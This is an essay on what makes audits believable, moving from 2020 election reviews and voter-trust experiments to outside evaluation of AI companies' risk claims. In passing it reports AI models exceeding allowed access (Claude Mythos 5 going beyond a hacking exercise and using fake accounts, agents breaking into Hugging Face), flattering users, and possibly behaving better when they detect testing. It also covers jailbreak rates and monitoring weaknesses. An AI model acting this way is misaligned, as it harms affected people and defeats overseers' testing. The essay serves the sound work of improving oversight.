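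### Comparing the reviews

| | Georgia hand count | Maricopa review | Antrim machine report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of custody | Counties kept the ballots, but with gaps in security and accounting | A contractor took the ballots and machines, and the county scrapped the machines | A court allowed copies of the data, and officials kept the ballots |
| Rules fixed in advance | Mostly, though the state switched to a full count two days before it began | Initially secret, and changed during the count | No published plan |
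| Both parties present | Yes, as observers and sometimes as counters | Republicans ran it, with Democratic experts admitted by legal settlement | No, one side's experts did the analysis |
| Trump's response | Rejected the result | Ignored the count and claimed fraud | Promoted the report and rejected its rebuttal |

Trump's responses depended on what the reviews found rather than how they were conducted. He praised the Antrim report, which had the fewest safeguards, and rejected the Georgia count, which had the most. Persuading the losing candidate is therefore a poor goal for an audit, because that candidate has more reason than almost anyone to reject it.

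The procedures had more effect on officials who had supported the loser but were responsible for establishing the facts. Raffensperger, Richer and McBroom all had access to the evidence and a political reason to doubt Biden's victory, yet all three accepted it. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to test whether ordinary voters find such people convincing.

### Auditing a model's records

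AI testers could use the same kind of random selection. Suppose a developer says its released model almost never gives dangerous help. The developer could first fix the full list of logged conversations, then let critics from both parties roll dice to choose which ones an independent team reads under privacy rules. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contained dangerous help, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 5% chance of containing none. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take 300,000 conversations, so this works better for common failures than for rare disasters.

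As in the pollution reanalysis, a sample cannot reveal records that someone left out. The auditors should therefore compare the number of conversations with an independent record, such as billing data, much as election officials compare the number of ballots with the list of people who voted.

AI models also need a chain of custody, because a developer might submit one version for testing and release another with weaker safeguards. To guard against this, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them, and let an inspector confirm that the version serving customers has the same hash. But a matching hash would not help if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. The testers would then be like Georgia's hand counters, who could read every ballot correctly without knowing whether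 the machine had printed what the voter chose.

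## Experiments on what makes an audit believed

Raffensperger and Richer could inspect their states' ballots and procedures themselves, but most voters hear about an audit in a few lines of news, if at all. Researchers can imitate this by describing an audit to some people, chosen at random, and comparing their trust in the election with that of people who saw something else.

### Hearing that an audit took place

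*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. One group read only that a Democrat had won a presidential election. A second also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two more groups read all of this and the size of the discrepancy the audit had found, which was either 0.02% or 1% of the total vote.

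News of the audit alone had no detectable effect. People's confidence that the right candidate had won rose by 0.005 on the study's scale, with a standard error of 0.027. The rise was 0.060 when the news included the 0.02% figure and 0.055 when it included the 1% figure. No version detectably changed people's views on whether the election was secure or whether officials had counted votes as voters intended. The evidence for even the small gains is weak. Only two of the nine comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least two significant results about 7% of the time.

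If the gains are real, it is odd that a 1% discrepancy reassured people about as much as one 50 times smaller. One percent of Georgia's 2020 vote would have been about 50,000 ballots, four times Biden's lead. Perhaps people had expected worse. Most Republicans in the survey thought that officials miscount more than 5% of ballots, and only 13% gave the realistic answer of less than 1%. An audit that finds 1% would reassure someone who expects 5%. An AI tester who publishes a test's error rate might also reassure readers who had expected a higher one.

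### Choosing between two audits

The same survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options with randomly varied features. Each person saw two counties whose audits differed in up to six ways, picked the county with the more reliable result, and did this three times. The researchers could then calculate how often people picked counties with a given feature, whatever their other features. If a feature makes no difference, people should pick counties that have it about 50% of the time.

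| Feature | Versions | Effect on people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Availability of results | Posted publicly, given to the media, or not shared | Public posting helped more than anything else, and withholding the results hurt most |
| Share of votes audited | 1%, 5% or 10% | Larger audits did better |
| Who did the audit | Local officials, state officials or an outside contractor | The contractor helped overall |
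| Ballots that differed | 0, 10 or 100 | No consistent effect |
| Winner's party | Republican or Democrat | None overall, because the parties' reactions cancelled out |
| Office | President or school board | None overall |

The contractor's advantage came from Republicans and independents. Democrats trusted a contractor less than they trusted officials. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to the Maricopa review and to a similar one in Wisconsin, where Republican legislators hired a former judge, Michael Gableman. The survey did not name the contractor, so Republicans may have pictured an accounting firm and Democrats may have pictured Cyber Ninjas. Calling an AI evaluator "independent" without naming it could cause the same problem.

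The conjoint experiment shows what people value in an audit once someone tells them its features. Outside the experiment, few voters would know whether an audit covered 1% or 10% of ballots, and about half of this sample said they did not know how many states hold audits.

### When an audit lowers confidence

An audit can also create doubt in people who had none. *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results* (Gerenday, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, reports an experiment in the Cooperative Election Study, a national academic survey. Audits, particularly partisan ones, could reduce confidence, mainly among Democrats and people whose candidate had won the last election. Gerenday attributes this to publicity around the Arizona audit, which led some voters to see audits as the losing party's way of overturning a result.

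One student's thesis is modest evidence, but it is consistent with the Democrats' dislike of contractors in the YouGov survey. The winner's supporters also have little to gain from an audit, so they mainly take news of one as a sign that somebody is contesting the result. Readers who already believe an AI risk finding could likewise take the announcement of a second review as a sign that someone wants to bury the finding. They would have less reason to suspect this if a rule required every finding to be reviewed.

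### Letting voters see the ballots

If public posting matters most, an official could also post the ballots. Leon County, Florida, has an online dashboard where anyone can look through audit results and images of individual ballots. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, showed some Florida voters this dashboard and others their own county's audit report, while a control group saw neither before answering questions. The two samples totaled 2,439 people. The researchers concluded that seeing audit results can raise confidence, that the format matters, and that interactive dashboards show promise.

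These are conference slides, so the conclusions are provisional. The researchers also helped to build the dashboard, which gives them a stake in its success. Because the control group saw nothing, people who had just looked through a dashboard could more easily guess what answer the researchers hoped for. A video about something unrelated would have been a better control. Still, this experiment comes closest to testing the effect of shared test artifacts. A dashboard might reassure people who never open a ballot image, because it shows that officials have left the count open to inspection.

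### Election officials on video

*Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects from short videos. The study surveyed nearly 8,500 people after the November 2022 elections, in Colorado, Georgia, Texas, Los Angeles County and a national sample. In the four local samples, some people watched a video about their own state's or county's elections, usually made by election officials, and others watched a car advertisement.

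The official videos raised viewers' trust in their own state's elections by an average of 0.12 points on a four-point scale, about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The gain ranged from 0.07 in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas. One of the two Colorado videos featured a Democratic and a Republican secretary of state together, and the other described a risk-limiting audit in Denver. The main analysis combined these two videos, so it can't be used to compare the effect of a bipartisan messenger with that of a technical explanation.

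In a second experiment, people in all five samples saw either an insurance advertisement or a video about elections in Virginia or Maricopa County. The election videos raised trust in other states' elections by 0.047 but barely changed trust in elections in the viewer's own state. This suggests that viewers were not just trying to please the researchers, since they would then probably have raised both answers.

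Gaudette and colleagues' data are too imprecise to support their claim that the effects do not vary by party. The estimated gain in trust in other states was 0.050 for Democrats and 0.057 for Republicans. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the parties was about ±0.07, which is larger than either gain, so the parties could have responded equally or quite unequally.

### Does the messenger matter?

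When Gaudette and colleagues asked a national sample whom they trusted to judge the fairness of elections, 50% chose state and local election officials and 17% chose their own party's leaders. They also review earlier experiments with party leaders, which had mixed results. In one, Republicans became more trusting after seeing Republican politicians affirm the 2020 result. In another, messages from Mitch McConnell and Arnold Schwarzenegger had no effect.

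To isolate the messenger's effect, researchers have to keep the message the same. In *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026) used a video about election safeguards made by the federal Election Assistance Commission, which let states put their own names on it. Among 3,551 people, the versions branded by California, Idaho and Iowa raised trust in those states' elections by 0.16 points more on a four-point scale than the federal version did. However, the state versions also showed a map of the state, so viewers may have responded to the local subject as much as to the local source.

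For another of their experiments, Richer repeated the words of one of his television interviews about Maricopa County in a public service announcement. The interview and the announcement each raised trust in the county's elections by about 0.27, with little difference between the parties. No version had a Democrat reading the same script, so the experiment cannot show whether Richer being a Republican helped.

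The content of a message also matters. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a video explaining a few important checks raised trust by 0.17, while one that quickly covered 48 checks raised it by only 0.08. Posters had no detectable effect. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) describes experiments on "prebunking", or giving people accurate information before they encounter a false claim. Scientific American reports that belief in false statements was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% among people who received the facts with a warning that they might hear false claims, and 10.6% among those who received the facts alone, so the warning apparently didn't help. A summary of an AI test should probably explain the three or four most important checks and leave out warnings about misinformation.

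### More trust and fewer votes

In *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, Cao and Athey tested the idea behind bipartisan review panels. They recruited about 14,000 registered voters by email in the two weeks before the 2022 elections. Half learned that both parties oversee elections and that neither can change the outcome alone. To encourage careful reading, the researchers first posed a quiz question and offered a chance to win a $20 gift card. The share of people who fully trusted the results rose by about 5 percentage points, with similar effects across the parties. A follow-up survey suggested that the gain lasted a month.

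About 12% of the people assigned to the message quit the survey, compared with under 1% of the control group, and this difference alone could raise measured trust. If 40 people in a group of 100 fully trust elections and 12 of the others leave, the share with full trust rises from 40% to 45%, though nobody has changed their mind. Cao and Athey report that the gain remained after a correction based on extreme assumptions about who had left.

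The message also reduced turnout by 1.4 percentage points. Turnout was measured from official records, so this result did not depend on who finished the survey. The drop was concentrated among Republicans who did not see Democrats as a serious threat. Among them, 59% of those who received the message voted, compared with 66% of those in the control group. Perhaps they felt less need to vote once they worried less about the other side. A credible assurance that both parties are watching AI companies might likewise lead some people to stop watching, which would be a mistake if the oversight were weak.

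### The Houston campaign

In 2023, Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues warned in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* that researchers knew little about how such messages work in the real world. Thad Kousser, who took part in several of the video studies, then investigated this with colleagues and published the results in Science Advances. Scimex summarises them in *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

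A statistical model identified roughly 148,000 voters around Houston, Texas, who were probably conservative and sceptical of how officials run elections. From late September 2024 until just before the November election, a random half received online videos, text messages, cable television spots, display advertisements and postcards about how officials enforce the laws that protect Texas elections. About 6,400 people from both halves answered a survey a month after the campaign began.

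The campaign did not increase general confidence in elections, reduce belief in illegal voting by non-citizens or raise turnout. It may have slightly increased trust in postal voting. This was the state where two official videos had produced the largest gain in the 2022 study.

The survey was large enough to detect an average gain of the size that Cao and Athey reported. With about 3,200 people in each half, the margin of error on a question that splits people evenly is about 2.5 percentage points, so an average gain of 5 points would have been clear. But that average includes everyone assigned to the campaign, even people who deleted the texts and threw away the postcards. If the messages raised trust by 5 points among people who took them in, and only a fifth did, the average gain would be 1 point, which a survey of this size could easily miss.

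### Why survey effects might vanish

Attention is therefore a strong candidate. In the 2022 video experiments, about nine in ten people could answer a question about what they had just watched. Researchers pay survey panels to watch, whereas voters in Houston could ignore the advertisements. UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections* describes a two-hour tour of Maricopa County's election facilities, which holds people's attention for much longer. The tour raised trust most among visitors who arrived sceptical, although people who sign up for a tour may be unusually open to persuasion.

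Repetition is a less convincing explanation. Before the 2024 election, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues showed people a federal video about election security (*Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*). Trust rose at once, but the researchers found no effect a week later and recommended repeating such messages. The Houston campaign did repeat its messages, in five formats, and was still running when researchers surveyed voters. Fading also isn't inevitable. Cao and Athey reported a month-long gain, and *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) argues that facts can have a lasting effect on Republicans.

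Competing claims probably mattered too. In the counter-framing experiment, some people watched the security video and then a video of Trump alleging fraud, and their trust still rose. But they saw only one fraud claim, immediately after the security video. Conservative voters in Houston had been hearing such claims for at least four years, and heard more during the campaign. The effects of ordinary political ads also usually fade before election day, and the same messages tend to stop working as the vote approaches. Campaigns persuade more people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Messages about AI may also persuade more people while the parties lack settled positions on it.

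The Houston voters were also a harder audience, since the researchers chose them for their likely distrust. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the least trusting people in the 2022 video study responded about as much as everyone else. But distrustful people who join survey panels may differ from those who don't.

An advertising campaign about an AI safety test would therefore probably persuade fewer people than its sponsors hoped. A tester might do better with something like the Maricopa tour, inviting local journalists and the staff of sceptical legislators from both parties to spend an afternoon watching the test and questioning the people who run it.

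### Who should deliver a warning about AI

In July and August 2026, the campaign consulting firm Engagious tested AI warnings that drew on different sources. Focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women used dials to rate a script as they listened. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three men with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

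This is weak evidence. The firm did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other arguments between the rounds, so nobody can tell how much the new example contributed. The firm was also looking for a message that would win support for regulation. Still, the result is consistent with the 2023 forecasting study, in which the sceptics said they wanted a demonstration of dangerous behaviour.

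A proper experiment would take one AI test and randomly vary who ran it, which party's official announced the result, and whether it found the AI dangerous or safe. Varying the result would show whether a finding persuades more people when it goes against its source's suspected bias.

The experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two messages on a question that splits people evenly. To have the same chance of detecting that the difference is 5 points larger in one party than in the other, it would need about 12,500, more than any of the video studies had. Researchers should also contact the same people a month later, preferably with a survey that appears unrelated, so that people who remember the first one are less likely to repeat the answer they think the researchers want.

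## Outside checks on AI companies' own risk claims

Third-party assessment is the evaluation of an AI model, or of a developer's safety claims, by an outside organisation. It can range from reading a company's report to working in its offices for months. The developer usually decides which outsiders may examine its model and how much they see.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, and it has eight claims. Anthropic thinks that:

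- its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly;
- the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm;
- it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere;
- severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations would probably do little harm;
- safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment;
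- safeguards would be somewhat likely to do so even if the misalignment were pervasive and unknown;
- it has considered the right threats;
- there is little risk from someone making a model misaligned on purpose.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but not check its records or test the models.

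The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

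If a risk is low only because a model's abilities are limited, it may not stay low with the next model. The other parts of the argument are harder to assess because several checks can fail for the same reason. Anthropic uses four kinds of evidence to argue that it has not missed pervasive misalignment, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Each kind alone makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic thinks that together they make it "very unlikely".

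If each of four independent checks would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time, all four would miss it about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If there is also a 20% chance that the model recognises when someone is examining it and behaves well throughout, the chance that all four miss it rises to about 21% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.008), and it would stay above 20% however many similar checks were added. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

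Anthropic engaged METR for the review but did not pay for it. METR is funded by donations and states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it substantial free access to their models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

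The veto still matters, because readers cannot know whether a company has suppressed a harsher review. Companies could announce each review when it begins, so people would notice if it was never published. Someone other than management could also request a review. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, may request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

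### More access, less to show for it

METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, in which Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research to be very low. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion, but because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, as it had for Opus 4.5, and METR objected to the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

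METR had much better access from August to October 2026, when Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

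The access also showed that the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in tone. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but many readers would have imagined a figure lower than 1.97.

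In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR could publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

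Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies go faster. That is a real danger if faster progress is the worry. But the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. The better access probably made METR's findings more accurate, but a reader who distrusts METR gained very little from it.

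### Reasons to distrust METR

Some readers distrust METR. In September, Bass (2026) alleged in a social media post that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", because a foundation that supports groups working on AI risk owns Anthropic stock. METR's account of its funding contradicts the claim that Anthropic pays it, and METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. But a list of donors cannot rule out every indirect interest, because a donor may have investments that readers don't know about.

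A bigger weakness in Bass's argument is that it gives readers no reason to prefer a reassuring report from METR over a worrying one, or the reverse. He claims that METR needs Anthropic to succeed, which would explain a reassuring report, and that it also profits from alarm, which would explain a worrying one.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a better case by quoting METR's own disclosures. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But the ties make it harder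 for METR to convince someone who already thinks AI companies and their critics belong to one social circle.

An evaluator that works with several companies depends less on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessing several companies together also makes it easier to notice if one withholds something the others provide.

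Even an evaluator with no power can prompt a company to find its own mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The pollution auditors had found missing deaths in a similar way, by going back to a fuller list.

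### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival companies have the expertise and computing power that many outside evaluators lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, and both published results that August. Each company chose its own tests and wrote its own report, and no neutral party oversaw the process.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine human oversight. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including ones about drugs and biological weapons. Every model from either company, except o3, flattered users to some degree.

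In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on them more often than on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Scorers have to decide whether declining counts as a success or a failure, as they do when firearms examiners answer "inconclusive".

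Anthropic's praise for o3 is probably the most persuasive result, because a company has little reason to flatter a competitor's product. The criticisms are weaker evidence. Each company might have wanted to make the other look bad, or might have held back because the other was also reporting on its models.

The companies tested each other's models through developer interfaces, with some safeguards switched off so that the tests could run. They could not inspect each other's weights or training. Each had developed its tests largely on its own models, so unfamiliar wording or software could have put the other company's models at a disadvantage. Neither report covered GPT-5, which OpenAI had released before the reports came out.

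### Government testers and government aims

A government can make demands of an AI company that a rival company or a charity cannot, but its testers answer to politicians. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security".

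The centre still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Its new mission also included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so it was now supposed to protect the same American companies whose products it examined.

That September it reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

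Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused the centre of presenting ordinary weaknesses as a security threat. He was partly right, since anyone who downloads an open model from any country can try to remove its safeguards. But one of the four American models in the comparison was also open, and a company that offers DeepSeek's model to customers should want to know how easily its safeguards fail.

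The choice of questions shows the policy aim more clearly than the answers do. Two months earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had called for evaluating Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The centre did not publish a similar test of whether models repeat the American government's preferred claims, so its figures could all be correct and still give a lopsided picture.

In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Secrecy could stop companies from training their models to pass the tests, but it would also let an administration soften a standard for a favoured company without anyone outside noticing.

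### Giving critics something to rerun

DeepSeek's critics could at least download the models and test them again. For most AI safety findings, a critic would need four shared test artifacts:

- **A fixed model version.** In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI, which had built the test, tried the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The released model was not the one from December, and the amount of computing and the set of problems differed too, so nobody could treat the second result as a simple check of the first.
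- **The test items.** A critic needs these to see whether the questions measure the danger in the headline.
- **The transcripts.** They show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused, or ran into a software fault.
- **The scoring code.** This includes the instructions for any AI system that grades the answers.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. She wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to form their own views, partly so that outsiders can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, acknowledges that its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

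An AI company and an outside evaluator can study the same transcripts and still disagree. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access, the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine transcripts and came out alongside the institute's own report. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. This dispute is much narrower than one over what the model did, and a new experiment could address it.

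Testers can check whether a model has trained on published questions by splitting a set of questions at random, publishing half and keeping the rest hidden. If a model scores 90% on 200 public questions and 70% on 200 hidden ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the model probably trained on the public ones.

If testers keep questions secret, a critic may suspect them of swapping the questions after seeing the results. The testers can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each question before the test, as a developer could for a model's files. They should first add a long random string to each question, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short question and check the guess against its hash.

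Fingerprints only prove that the items haven't changed, so someone still has to check their quality. Reviewers from both parties could roll dice to choose 50 items from a hidden set of 1,000 and read them in a secure room. If 100 of the 1,000 were badly written, the sample would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one. The testers could then publish the harmless items from the sample and replace them in the hidden set. Items that might help someone build a weapon would have to stay in the room.

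Outside testing can expose the tester's questions or the developer's model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how an outsider who tests a model through the developer's service has to send the questions in readable form, so the developer could keep them. The usual alternative is for the developer to hand over the model's weights, which developers almost never do. In August 2026 Andrew Trask and 29 co-authors reported a live trial of a method for keeping both the questions and the model confidential, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Methods like this normally depend on secure hardware or software, so both sides still have to trust whoever built it.

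A simpler remedy is to let a reviewer read the unredacted document and report whether the redactions matter. Anthropic gave METR its draft with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Supervised access of the kind the Health Effects Institute arranged would go further, because the outside team could run its own analyses.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

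Companies would also need to agree on what to measure. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

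Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigned probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For a passage of three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options.

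Perplexity is attractive as a shared measure because it needs no human or AI grader, it improves gradually, and testers can compute it on text written after the model's training ended. It would still need careful rules, partly because the score depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a passage of 100 characters a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If one splits the passage into 25 tokens, its perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. If the other splits it into 20, its perplexity is 2⁵, or 32, although their predictions were equally good. Measuring uncertainty per character removes this difference.

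Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can make the model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, which is what perplexity measures.

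Kaplan's objection is strong, even though he works for a competitor. A limit on perplexity alone would leave a company free to add dangerous abilities after the measurement. But tests of those abilities have weaknesses too. In the November assessment, METR used an index that combines many benchmarks, and Brinsa reports that its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about task difficulty. Perplexity could work as one of several measures, with the text, the model version and the calculation open to inspection. Developers' existing capability thresholds, which each company writes for itself, would be a poor substitute.

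### Who hires the auditor

Before any of this becomes compulsory, the tester's position depends largely on the developer's goodwill:

| Check | Who chose the tester | Who controlled publication | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic | Anthropic, which had a veto | The full review, but not the internal report |
| METR's November assessment | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information | The main conclusions, without most of the best evidence |
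| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests | The two companies | Each company, for its own report | Results and a description of the tests |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The government, with developers' consent for unreleased models | The government | Selected evaluations |

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside checks. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. It resembles the California and New York laws under which developers publish safety frameworks, so the public should be able to see the rules a company has set itself. Much of the evidence behind an audit will probably stay confidential, and a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

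Developers will probably choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do with accountants. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen half of the factories they studied, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone.

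Illinois could copy this by charging developers a fee and drawing auditors from an approved list. To make the audits credible to both parties, leaders of each party could strike a few names from the list before the draw. But few organisations can yet audit an advanced AI company, and most of them have worked with one.

Evaluators based inside the companies would see more than an annual auditor. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. But bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them.

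Anthropic started its own version in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. METR's earlier review had no guarantee against such a veto.

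Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have the right expertise, own no shares in the company they examine and not depend on it financially. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Using evaluators with different interests should make it harder to dismiss them all for the same reason, though Anthropic still chooses them.

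People who share an office for months may also become reluctant to embarrass one another. Regulators who place staff in banks often rotate them for this reason. An AI evaluator could rotate its staff too, and ask colleagues who have never worked at the company to review each report before the company sees it.
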